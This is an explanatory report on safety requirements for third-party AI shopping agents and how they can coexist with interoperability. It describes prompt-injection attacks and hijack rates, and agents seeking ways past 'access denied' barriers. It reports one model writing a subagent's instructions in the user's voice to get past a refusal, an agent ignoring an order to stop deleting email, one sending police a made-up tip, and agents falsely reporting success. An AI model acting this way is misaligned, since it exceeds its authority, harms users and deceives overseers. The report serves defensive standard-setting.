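# Safety Standards for Third-Party AI Agents, and How They Can Coexist with Interoperability

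## What is a third-party AI agent, and what does it need from a platform?

A third-party AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on an online platform for a user and is supplied by someone other than the platform or its owner. The platform may be a shop, a bank's website, an app store or a phone's operating system. The agent usually runs on the same kind of large language model as a chatbot, which returns text and waits for the next message. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) explain in *Designing Loyalty* that an agent instead takes a goal from the user and chooses the steps itself, using other software as it goes.

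Several companies now offer such agents to consumers. Meta's Muse is free. OpenAI launched Dots for paying ChatGPT users in late September 2026, and xAI's Grok and a messaging-based agent, Instinct, do similar errands. Muse had 10 million users in October, about a quarter of them shopping through an agent, according to a CNBC article quoted in Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026). Agents still account for only 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide, according to the consultancy Bain. They are also unreliable at shopping. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that when the card company Visa tested 22 agents on buying a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, 57% of the attempts ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion.

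Suppose a woman has an account with an online grocer and tells an outside agent to reorder last week's groceries, spend no more than $120 and have them delivered on Thursday. Her instruction is a delegation, which gives the agent authority to do things she is already entitled to do. The limits she sets (these goods, this sum, this one order) are the delegation's scope. She can later withdraw the authority, which is called revocation, and the agent's access must then stop.

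To do the job, the agent has to read her order history, check prices and stock, fill a basket and pay. All of that depends on interoperability, the ability of one company's product to work with another company's service.

### Two ways into the store

The grocer may have an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send it requests in a fixed format. The agent's provider typically registers with the grocer first and receives an identifier. The user then signs in on the grocer's own page, sees which permissions the agent is asking for, and agrees. The grocer issues a token, a string of characters that stands for that permission, and the agent attaches it to each request. Many such systems follow OAuth, a standard for giving an outside program limited access to an account without sharing the user's password.

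On this route the store knows which company's agent is calling, for which customer and for what purpose. It can let the agent view past orders but not pay, and it can cap the number of requests per minute. It can cancel a single token when a user withdraws permission, or cancel the provider's registration and cut off all its users. The route is available only if the store chooses to build the interface.

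However, the agent can only request permissions that the store offers. If the store offers a "place orders" permission with no spending cap, the $120 limit exists only in the agent's instructions, and the store cannot enforce it. Payment companies can provide some of the missing control. Wahba describes OpenAI's Wallet, which connects agents to American Express, Visa and Mastercard and lets them pay within limits that the customer sets.

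The agent can instead use the store's website, reading each page, clicking the button to repeat an order and continuing to the checkout. The store doesn't have to set anything up for this. What the store sees depends on where the browser runs. If it runs on the user's own laptop, the agent works in a session where she has already logged in. The requests come from her usual device and home connection, so the store's records show a customer shopping, though perhaps unusually quickly. If the browser runs on the provider's servers, the login comes from a data centre and a machine the store has never seen. A login with a stolen password can look the same. The provider can label the traffic as an agent's, but anyone can copy a simple label or leave it off.

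Some products use both routes. OpenAI's Dots agents run on cloud computers and can connect to thousands of apps, with controls that require approval for actions, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users*.

Wherever the browser runs, the store has only crude control over an agent's visit to its website. It can block internet addresses, set puzzles meant for humans (CAPTCHAs), ask for the password again before payment, or forbid agents in its terms of service. It cannot easily let an agent reorder goods but keep it off the page where the user changes her delivery address. Marro and Torr (2026), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, attribute this to web pages having no agreed way to state which actions an agent may take or how often, whereas APIs normally come with permissions and rate limits. This gap may push site owners towards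 blanket bans.

The user also loses precise control over what the agent can do. An agent in a logged-in browser can do nearly everything she can, so any limits she sets hold only if the agent respects them. To revoke its access, she has to end the session and, if she shared her password, change it. American Express told customers in November 2026 that agents signing in with customers' credentials might no longer be able to connect. Web pages also contain text written by strangers, which exposes the agent to prompt injection, where it wrongly obeys planted text as an instruction.

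### Interoperability without the platform's consent

The website route is crude, but unlike the API, it doesn't need the store's agreement. Connecting two companies' services has usually required money to build and maintain the connection, as well as cooperation between the companies. A large platform had little reason to help its customers use a rival.

Marro and Torr argue that agents weaken both obstacles. A language model can translate between two services' data formats and write the connecting code, so connecting to an existing API takes little work. Where no API exists, the agent can use the web pages made for people. They conclude that interoperability becomes "effectively unavoidable". They call the result universal interoperability, where any two digital services can exchange data and use each other's functions through an AI adapter. Their main evidence is progress on WebArena, a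 set of test tasks on realistic websites, where the best agent score rose from 8.87% in 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026. Humans score 78.24%.

Events in the autumn of 2026 support the technical half of this argument better than its conclusion. Agents can operate the pages, but CNBC found that logins and CAPTCHAs still stop them. Amazon, which had already sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent, has blocked agents from its site entirely. According to a report in The Verge, quoted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), Delta Air Lines stops agents from booking tickets, JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab keep them out of customers' accounts, and Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme. Meta made agreements with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy rather than fight Amazon. An agent built to evade these blocks could probably get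 past many of them, but companies with reputations to protect seem to prefer permission, so the platform's consent still matters a good deal.

Marro and Torr anticipate some of this. They describe sites that send suspected AI crawlers through decoy pages full of nonsense, and they accept that platforms have to recover the cost of serving automated traffic. They also concede that lock-in may move from platforms to agents. An agent with enough users gains bargaining power over the sites it visits, and its provider may favour services it has a commercial arrangement with.

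### Scrapers, exported files and in-house assistants

Some sites that block agents are trying to block scrapers. A scraper copies pages, usually in bulk, for whoever runs it, without a request from any customer of the site. The agent in the grocery example enters one account, at the account holder's request, to place one order. Parvez (2026) notes in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* that detection systems confuse the two, and an August audit by the security company Billions Network found that Target sometimes blocked shopping agents by accident.

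Written rules can also group scraping with agents that act for a user. CX Network's *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist* quotes an eBay policy that bans scraping and "buy-for-me agents" in the same sentence. The two can overlap, though, because an agent that compares prices at ten shops reads a lot of pages, and its provider may keep what it reads.

Data portability, which is distinct from interoperability, lets a user take a copy of her data elsewhere. EU data protection law gives her a right to a machine-readable copy. With her order history, a second grocer could suggest a basket on her first visit, which makes it easier for her to leave the first. An outside agent would still need interoperability to reorder for her from the grocer she already uses.

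A store can also have its own assistant, which needs no one else's permission to enter. Instacart, the grocery delivery company, launched one called Clementine in September 2026 (Moon, 2026, *Instacart now has its own AI assistant called Clementine*). By early December the company was testing advertisements in it, according to *Instacart Tests Ads in AI Shopping Assistant Clementine* (PYMNTS, 2026).

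An in-house assistant can also be a third-party agent when it acts on another company's platform. Amazon's Buy for Me, which Genasci Smith and colleagues discuss, buys goods from other shops' websites while the shopper stays in Amazon's app, so it is a third-party agent to those shops.

### Agent advocates and platform agents

Users can't tell whose interests an agent serves just from knowing that it comes from a third party. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) distinguish intermediaries in general by whether they represent one side or go between two, whose interests they advance, and how far they decide what the two sides can do with each other. A lawyer, for example, should represent one client. In their account, today's big platforms go between buyers and sellers, advance their own interests, and shape how the two sides deal with each other.

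A platform agent extends that arrangement to AI. An existing or aspiring platform company controls it and designs it to act in the company's interests. An agent advocate acts only for the user, and may run on her own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. If the grocer has run out of her usual coffee, an advocate picks a substitute that suits her taste and budget, while a platform agent might pick the brand that paid for placement.

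Kapoor and colleagues worry about platform agents for two reasons. First, current recommendation systems use statistics from billions of users to steer people, usually with only a small effect on any one person, but an agent that has handled a person's mail, shopping and calendar for years could steer that person individually. Second, the agent would be hard to give up, because a replacement would start with no knowledge of the user. Advocates, by contrast, could provide what they call "bottom-up interoperability", for example by running a group chat across several messaging services that do not connect to one another.

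The paper also presents objections to its own proposal. Platform agents may be more convenient, and large companies have more data, engineers and security practice to support them. Nobody has worked out how to make an agent reliably loyal to its user. A company that starts out building advocates may abandon that goal if it runs short of money. Kapoor and colleagues reply that platform agents and advocates are two ends of a continuum, and that the aim is to move as far towards advocates as is feasible and safe.

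Muse shows why a continuum is more useful than two categories. It is a third-party agent at Walmart, but Meta, the company behind it, is one of the world's largest platform companies. Meta plans to fund Muse with a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), which gives it a reason to prefer shops that pay. Dots users pay OpenAI directly, so OpenAI has less of that motive, though it may have others. Users have little means of finding out about such conflicts of interest. Genasci Smith and colleagues report that no rule or standard mechanism makes agent companies disclose them.

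### Who has something at stake

The woman ordering groceries wants the right goods at a fair price, and she wants to choose her own agent. She also needs privacy, because an agent with access to several accounts can infer things she never disclosed, such as an illness or money trouble. The agent's provider needs revenue, and it needs access to the store because an agent that the big shops refuse is of little use.

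For the store, a bad agent means fraud, refunds and angry customers. It also has a less public interest. Retailers such as Amazon want to hold on to human attention, which they can sell to advertisers and use to pitch extra purchases, as Goswami (2026) observes in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*. An agent with a fixed list and a $120 limit is a poor audience for either. In-house assistants, on the other hand, seem to pay. Wahba cites an estimate from the consultancy Kearney that Amazon's assistant supported $12 billion of additional sales in a year, and Walmart's report that users of its assistant Sparky spent 35% more per order than the average customer. (The Walmart figure may partly reflect who chooses to use Sparky.)

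Sellers, here the makers of the coffee and the cereal, want agents to find their products and compare them fairly. Those who buy sponsored placements lose out if no human looks at the page, though EMARKETER's *Grocers race to release AI assistants* (2026) notes that grocers' own assistants can also provide new advertising space. Bystanders have the weakest position because they agreed to nothing. They include the housemate whose purchases are in the same order history and other customers who can't get a Thursday delivery because agents have taken all the slots.

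Nearly everyone on this list gains if somebody catches unsafe agents early. The store is usually best placed to do it, because it sees the logins, baskets, payments and complaints of all the customers who use an agent. Each user sees only her own orders, and the provider has reason to play down the agent's faults. But the store often competes with the agent, through its own assistant or for the customer's attention, which gives it a financial interest in finding the agent unsafe.

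Amazon's treatment of Muse is the clearest current example. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency when it blocked the agent in September 2026, as Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, but it did so during an industry fight over who controls the customer relationship. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said he expects to work with outside agents eventually, given the right "value exchange", which is a commercial condition rather than a safety one. eBay forbids agents to place orders without human review but allows bots with prior permission, such as OpenAI's, according to MediaPost's *eBay Blocks Third-Party Agentic Agents, Looks For New Attribution Models*.

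None of this proves bad faith. In more than half of the failed runs in Visa's test, the agent bought something that did not meet the customer's stated requirements. Retailers that have to handle the returns have an honest reason to be wary. Companies also don't always block rival agents. Walmart lets Muse in even though it has Sparky to promote.

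## What goes wrong when agents act for users?

The agents that made unsuitable purchases in Visa's test were trying to do the job but did it badly. Agents can also fail because an outsider takes control of them, or because a seller or the agent's own provider biases their choices. Any of these failures can expose private information. Large numbers of agents can also cause trouble for a shop even when each one works as intended.

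### Hijacking by planted text

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page or email as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell the user's instructions from anyone else's text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of her inbox, a hijacked agent forwards the messages too. The security researcher David Kohlbrenner said in a University of Washington article that agents are "still open to attacks that human users wouldn't fall for".

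Planted text also seems to work better than asking an agent outright to break its rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Attacks planted in outside content succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct requests.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The scenarios included e-commerce, email, booking systems and programming. In most of them, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no hint of it. In one, attackers had to get the agent to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so that the user would miss the deadline.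 Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Participants could see the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A criminal usually wouldn't, so Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound for a single attempt. With repeated attempts, however, participants succeeded at least once against even Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

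Newer models resist these attacks better. Gray Swan, the security company that ran the contest, keeps a benchmark of about 1,800 successful attacks and estimates the chance that at least one of 15 tries will work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, reports a chance of 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, released the same month. Most models from other companies in Anthropic's comparison scored between 24% and 53%.

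Anthropic also tested browser agents, which are closer to the grocery example. It built 110 environments containing attacks and made ten attempts in each. With the safeguards switched off, 29 of the 1,100 attempts (2.64%) hijacked Fable 5.1. With one filter scanning what the agent read and another checking its actions, none did. In 21 of the 29 successful attacks, the product had passed the request to an older model, as it does when a safety filter blocks the new one. An agent's resistance to hijacking therefore depends on the whole product, not only on the advertised model.

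The problem may remain despite the score of zero. The 110 environments were not a random sample of real attacks, and even if they had been, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.7% of environments. Anthropic also developed the attacks against an older model rather than the one being tested.

How well an agent resists prompt injection depends heavily on the attacker. In July, no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, which prompted The Decoder's article *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Gray Swan has since trained an automated attacker on the same coding scenarios used for the test. That attacker succeeded in 91% of attempts against Opus 5 without filters and 18% with the filter that scans incoming text. Anthropic considers this attacker to have far greater advantages than a real one. Fortune (2025) reported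 that OpenAI expected some attacks on AI browsers to persist, and OpenAI describes prompt injection as an open challenge.

### What a 1% hijack rate means

After Anthropic improved the safeguards on its browser extension, the success rate of an adaptive attacker against Claude Opus 4.5 fell to 1.4%. Anthropic said that even 1% is a "meaningful risk".

Suppose each malicious page has a probability *p* of hijacking the agent, independently of the others. The chance of at least one hijack over *n* malicious pages is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, the chance is 9.6% after 10 malicious pages, 50% after 69, and 63% after 100.

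Most pages are harmless. If an agent reads 50 pages a day and one page in 10,000 is malicious (both numbers are illustrative), it meets fewer than two malicious pages a year, and its user has about a 1.8% chance each year of having the agent hijacked. Many people would accept that risk for a grocery order, though perhaps not for a bank account. Across 10 million users, about as many as Muse had in October, roughly 180,000 people would have a hijacked agent each year.

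But the independence assumption is doubtful. The 29 successful attacks in Anthropic's browser test fell in 10 of the 110 environments. If every attempt had an independent 2.64% chance of success, about 26 environments would have had a success. Some planted texts work repeatedly on a given agent, and most never work. In the extreme case where 1% of texts always succeed and the rest always fail, an agent that reads the same text 100 times has a 1% chance of being hijacked, rather than the 63% that independence would imply.

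That helps a user who keeps meeting the same attack, but it is bad for users as a group. A text that works on one copy of an agent will probably work on the others, and an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. Attackers can also test many texts and keep the ones that succeed. These often work on rival products too. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the 44 contest attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the attacks succeeded against the other models at rates of 44% to 81%. A yearly average of 180,000 could therefore come from several years with few cases and one week with very many.

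### Misread tasks and exceeded scope

Agents have become good at following simple instructions in controlled settings. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that displayed eight products on one page, and told agents to stay within a budget or to pick a certain colour or brand. The newest models they tested made almost no mistakes, but the same models did worse when they weren't told what to look for. When products differed only in price, GPT-4.1 failed to choose a slightly cheaper one about 9% of the time. Those models are more than a year old, but Visa's more recent test suggests that agents still struggle in real shops, where it is harder to check whether a product meets the stated requirements.

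An agent can also exceed its scope by doing something extra that the user never authorised, even when it understands the task. OpenAI tests for this in simulated workplaces with email, browsing and sales software. The tests deliberately use ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but every task has a safe solution. OpenAI runs them with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the agent when to stop and ask the user.

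| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| All unintended outcomes | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

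Because the tasks are traps, these rates are a poor guide to how often ordinary errands go wrong. Comparing the columns is more useful. An agent can ask the user for approval only when it recognises a step as risky. Asking first prevented most of the older model's unauthorised transactions. It reduced Astra's much less, though Astra already made fewer, and it didn't reduce Astra's data leaks.

Another OpenAI test checks whether an agent respects a barrier such as an "access denied" message, as OpenAI wants it to. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards. Still, a store that turns an agent away can't assume the agent will stop trying.

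Agents can also misstate what the user has authorised. Anthropic found an internal case in which Fable 5.1 asked a subagent, a helper running on the same kind of model, to post a code review. The subagent refused because the order had not come from a user. Fable 5.1 then started a new subagent and wrote its instructions as though the human user were speaking. Any system that relies on an agent's own account of what its user authorised could be misled in the same way. Anthropic saw Fable 5.1 get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the internal outputs it monitored.

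### Steering by sellers, platforms and providers

A seller may be able to influence an agent without hijacking it, just by adding a persuasive sentence to a product description. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much such a sentence is worth. They showed models two products with the same price, ratings and specifications, and added one sentence to the description of one of them, such as "Only a few left in stock." Then they raised that product's price in steps until the model chose it only half the time. The price difference at that point is the sentence's price-equivalent. They also swapped the products' positions and moved the sentence from one product to the other, so that neither the order nor the product itself could explain the result.

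In 113,472 trials with headphones and coffee machines, six kinds of added wording had price-equivalents ranging from 1.6% to 21.4%. On $100 headphones, the weakest was worth $1.60 to the seller and the strongest $21.40. They looked equally strong when prices were equal because each won at least 95% of choices.

Some of this influence is reasonable, since a sensible shopper might pay a little more for a product that 10,000 customers really did choose. But the models couldn't check that claim, and a dishonest seller could make it for free. It is harder to defend paying more because of wording alone. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" state the same fact, yet the first version produced one of the largest premiums. Buecheler and colleagues mostly tested older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so the exact percentages may not hold for current agents.

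Agents' choices also depend on a product's position on the page, which the platform controls. Allouah and colleagues randomly shuffled the eight products in their mock shop 500 times for each of eight categories, and varied the prices, ratings and labels. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature added to or subtracted from a product's appeal. They estimated that GPT-4.1 was nearly nine times as likely to choose a product at the top left as the same product at the bottom right. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the middle columns. Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced the bias. It also remained when the agents received a ranked list of data instead of a web page, so moving agents from websites to APIs would not remove it.

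Sellers can use AI to exploit these habits. When Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite a product's description to appeal to the shopping agents, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the agent. The gain was statistically significant in only a quarter of the experiments, but a rewrite costs almost nothing.

Evidence on steering by the agent's own provider is much weaker. A provider that takes a cut of sales, as Meta plans to do with Muse, has a clear motive to steer users, but there seems to be no published measurement of a consumer agent favouring its provider's partners. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models how sellers and platforms could both profit from agents' biases. The model assumes that position counts for roughly eight to ten times as much as quality and price, so it is better evidence of what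 could happen than of how often it does.

Outsiders would also find provider steering hard to detect. In the mock shop, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time, even though nobody had paid to influence their choices. Differences that large could easily mask a modest commercial bias.

### Leaks of private data

Browsers have long enforced the same-origin policy, which prevents a page from one site from reading or changing a page from another. A malicious site open in one tab therefore can't see the bank account open in the next. An agent that can read both pages can carry information between them.

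In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents in January and February 2026. They completed a data theft on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, in which the agent read content from a second site embedded in a malicious page and submitted it to the attacker. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet also gave their agents enough access for such a theft if a prompt injection succeeded. In these browsers, the separation between sites used to be enforced by a fixed technical rule but is now only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. The study used dummy data and a small number of manual tests, so it shows that the weakness exists but not how often attacks would succeed.

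Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. The security company demonstrated data theft and session confusion, in which actions end up in the wrong login session. It did not name the products because their makers declined to coordinate disclosure.

Agents can leak data even when no one is attacking them. In OpenAI's workplace tests, Astra sent data where it shouldn't in about 4% of runs, and ambiguous instructions or lookalike files can be enough to cause such a leak. The leak may also harm bystanders, such as the housemate in the shared order history or anyone who has written to the user, and they have no settings they can change to prevent it.

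### Many agents at once

Shops worry that agents will flood their sites with requests or grab scarce goods and delivery slots. The worry is plausible, because a single agent can compare prices on dozens of pages in the time a person takes to read one. There seems to be no good public measurement of the load from agents, but it may not yet be large at most shops, since agents make 0.4% of e-commerce transactions.

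There is better evidence that agents could distort a market by choosing alike. Millions of shoppers with different tastes could end up relying on the same model. In some of the categories that Allouah and colleagues tested, agents concentrated on a few products and never chose certain brands. A small change to a shared model can also redirect a lot of spending, so a seller could lose many of its customers overnight without having changed anything. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent switched from favoring products in the bottom row of the page to favoring those in the top row, and market shares shifted as a result.

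Agents can also make bad deals when they negotiate with other agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents negotiated with businesses' agents. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* reports that the customers' agents were so inclined to accept the first offer that replying quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality. The literature review in *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) mentions negotiating agents that overspent or agreed to unreasonable deals.

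One agent can also cause another to misbehave. OpenAI gave models a browsing task on a computer with a simulated message board, where posts urged agents to share private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the posts in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so the gap between the two models is more informative than the 52% figure.

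### Incidents and disclosure

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests. Well-documented cases of a consumer losing money or data to a hijacked shopping agent are hard to find. This is only mildly reassuring, because agents are new to most users and a good attack leaves no trace in the reply that the user reads. The agent's activity log might show what happened, but Dziemian and colleagues note that such logs are too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively. A victim might blame the store or her own carelessness instead of the agent.

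Developers could fill part of the gap by publishing more of their own results. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents in categories including autonomy and control, evaluation and safety, and records what their developers do and do not share. It notes that even who develops the most influential agents is unclear.

The largest companies disclosed prompt-injection results unevenly, according to a VentureBeat comparison from spring 2026. Anthropic published results for four settings, including browsers. OpenAI published them for one, connections to other apps, and Google published none for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI's September card covers more. Even so, a store comparing two agents' resistance to hijacking may find a detailed table for one and nothing for the other. The companies also choose their own attackers and safeguards, so even published results can be hard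 to compare.

### Do platforms' own agents fail in the same ways?

The browser studies suggest that platforms' own agents have these faults too, which complicates the case for restricting only outside agents. Google supplies both Chrome and the Gemini agent inside it, yet Roesner and Kohlbrenner place that combination among the riskier ones, along with the outside agent Claude for Chrome. Microsoft's Copilot in Edge, also an in-house agent, did better because it could do less. The risk depended more on what the browser let the agent read and do than on who supplied the agent.

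A weakness called BragJack follows the same pattern. Ofonagoro (2026), in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*, reports that a malicious browser extension could manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome. The weakness affected both in-house and third-party agents, though it was shown in a demonstration by researchers, not in widespread criminal use.

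Shops' own assistants have had less public testing. No study seems to have tested, say, Walmart's Sparky and an outside agent against the same attacks. If both run on similar language models and read the same reviews and product descriptions, planted text and flattering claims should work on both. The in-house assistant may be more exposed to steering because its owner sells advertising and decides the order in which products appear.

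A hijacked outside agent can do more damage than a grocer's own assistant, because the assistant usually sees only one shop's data, while the outside agent may also have access to the user's email, bank and calendar. The grocer can also monitor its own assistant closely and switch it off at once, but it may not recognise an outside agent that uses the customer's browser. These differences could justify extra requirements for outside agents that combine several accounts or conceal what they are, but they are a poor reason to treat vulnerability to prompt injection as a problem that only outside agents have.

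## Which safety requirements should agents meet?

Ten requirements would address most of the failures described above. Some make an agent less likely to go wrong, and others limit the damage when it does. They also differ in when they can be checked. An assessor can try to hijack an agent before it gets access to a platform, but excessive traffic appears only once people are using the agent, and disloyalty may show up only in a review of many past purchases.

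| Requirement | Main failure it addresses | When someone can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit and limited authority | The agent does something extra, or a hijacker inherits wide powers | Before access |
| Prompt revocation | The agent carries on after the user withdraws permission | Before access |
| Limits on passing authority to other agents | A helper agent does what the user never allowed | Before access |
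| Resistance to hijacking | Prompt injection | Before access, with repeat tests |
| Minimal data use | Leaks and oversharing | Agent's behaviour before access, provider's later use afterwards |
| Rate limits | Flooded sites, bulk buying | In use |
| Action records | Hidden mistakes, disputes over who did what | In use |
| Incident reporting | The same failure hitting many users | Afterwards |
| Confirmation before costly or irreversible acts | Misread tasks, unauthorised transactions | Before access and in use |
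| Loyalty | Steering by the provider or a seller | Partly before access, mostly afterwards |

### What an assessor can test before access

An agent's authority should be defined by a list of what it may do, because a list of forbidden acts will have gaps. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an Anthropic incident in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. They did not prohibit submitting forms in general, and the model sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved killing, but a spam filter caught it.

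If an agent has a list of permitted actions, ordinary software can block everything else. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, separates deterministic controls, which are fixed rules outside the model, from probabilistic ones, such as filters that flag suspicious text. A $120 spending cap is deterministic if the payment system enforces it, but not if it is only written in the agent's instructions. An assessor can test the cap by having the agent attempt a $121 order. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter test for agents at banks, in which an agent fails if its login permits an undeclared type of action, even if the agent never takes one. The drawback for users is that a narrowly authorised agent gets stuck more often, for example when the usual coffee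 is out of stock and the substitute costs more than the cap allows.

Revocation also has to work without the agent's cooperation. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an agent that began deleting a safety researcher's email, although she had told it to confirm before acting, and ignored her order to stop. Genasci Smith and colleagues recommend short-lived credentials that cover a single task and the user can cancel in real time. An assessor can withdraw permission halfway through a task and measure how long the agent's requests still succeed. Short-lived permission is a nuisance for recurring errands, such as a weekly grocery order, because the user has to keep renewing it.

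The same test should cover any helper agents. Hsu and colleagues point out that subagents can together do something none of them could do alone, as when one retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it, so an assessor has to test the whole system. A helper should also get its limits from a record of what the user authorised, not from the calling agent's account of it, because Fable 5.1 once wrote instructions in its user's voice. This requirement may rule out some useful specialist agents that can't read such a record.

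To test for hijacking, an assessor needs attackers who adapt to the agent, and the standard has to specify how many attempts they get and which safeguards are on. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that many agent security problems still lack standard benchmarks. It also describes reducing the harm from successful attacks by restricting what the agent can do. Data theft by prompt injection requires an agent that can read private data, read untrusted content and send information out, a combination that some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta". A grocery agent that can send data only to the grocer and the payment company is much less useful to a thief, but it also can't email a customer's receipt to her housemate.

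Minimal data use is easy to test. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on simulated bookings. Each agent held a profile of 12 invented personal details, including a passport number and a health condition, so that a program could detect which ones reached the seller. When the booking form included two "recommended" fields that the service didn't need, the share of runs in which the agent sent an unnecessary detail rose from 2.4% to 58%.

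How a provider later uses the data is harder to test, because an outsider would need to audit the provider's systems. Genasci Smith and colleagues would let providers use the data only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to other uses, such as advertising or model training. A strict rule has a drawback here too, because an agent that forgets the user's preferences has to ask for them again.

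### What to watch in use and review afterwards

A platform can enforce rate limits itself by counting requests, orders or failed payments. Limits protect the site's capacity, and a cap on transactions per hour also stops a hijacked agent from repeating a theft many times. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests separate channels for agents, with looser limits than the human website has, to attract them. If a malicious text started spreading from agent to agent, the platform could close that channel and leave the website open to people. A low limit slows price comparison for users, and a shop might set one to discourage comparison.

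Action records should come from software outside the model, because agents' own reports are unreliable. Liu also tested cancellations that the platform obstructed. The agents failed to cancel in 440 runs, and in 184 of those they told the user that they had succeeded. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) advises organisations to send the person a receipt for each consequential action, with a way to challenge or undo it. An assessor can check the action records against the platform's own. A log of everything the agent read would be a privacy risk, so it is probably better to keep actions and approvals and discard most page contents.

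Incident reporting can help protect other users from problems that one user has already had. Genasci Smith and colleagues want providers of consumer agents to report unauthorised actions, financial damage and major departures from instructions to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, with shorter deadlines for worse incidents. A provider can show in advance that it has a reporting procedure, but checking whether it follows the procedure requires comparing its reports with complaints and platform records later. The number of reports is a poor measure of safety, since an honest provider will file more. The main drawback for users is a small loss of privacy, because reports may include their data.

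### Confirmation and approval fatigue

If an agent asks the user before taking a costly or irreversible action, she has a chance to catch a mistake or a hijacking. But people stop reading prompts when they see too many, a problem researchers call approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers of a coding agent each saw a clearly dangerous command in a permission prompt partway through a session. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for that checker, and people might refuse more often when their own files or accounts are at risk. Even so, users of the real product approve 97% of permission prompts.

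Yan's participants, 113 people from outside the software industry, were more careful. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task.

The extra actions included buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading the user's bank transactions. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the extra ones. Others saw prompts only for actions that a model had flagged. The model flagged all seven extra actions, but participants let through almost half of them. Another group wrote rules in advance for spending, publishing, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the extra actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of the extra actions.

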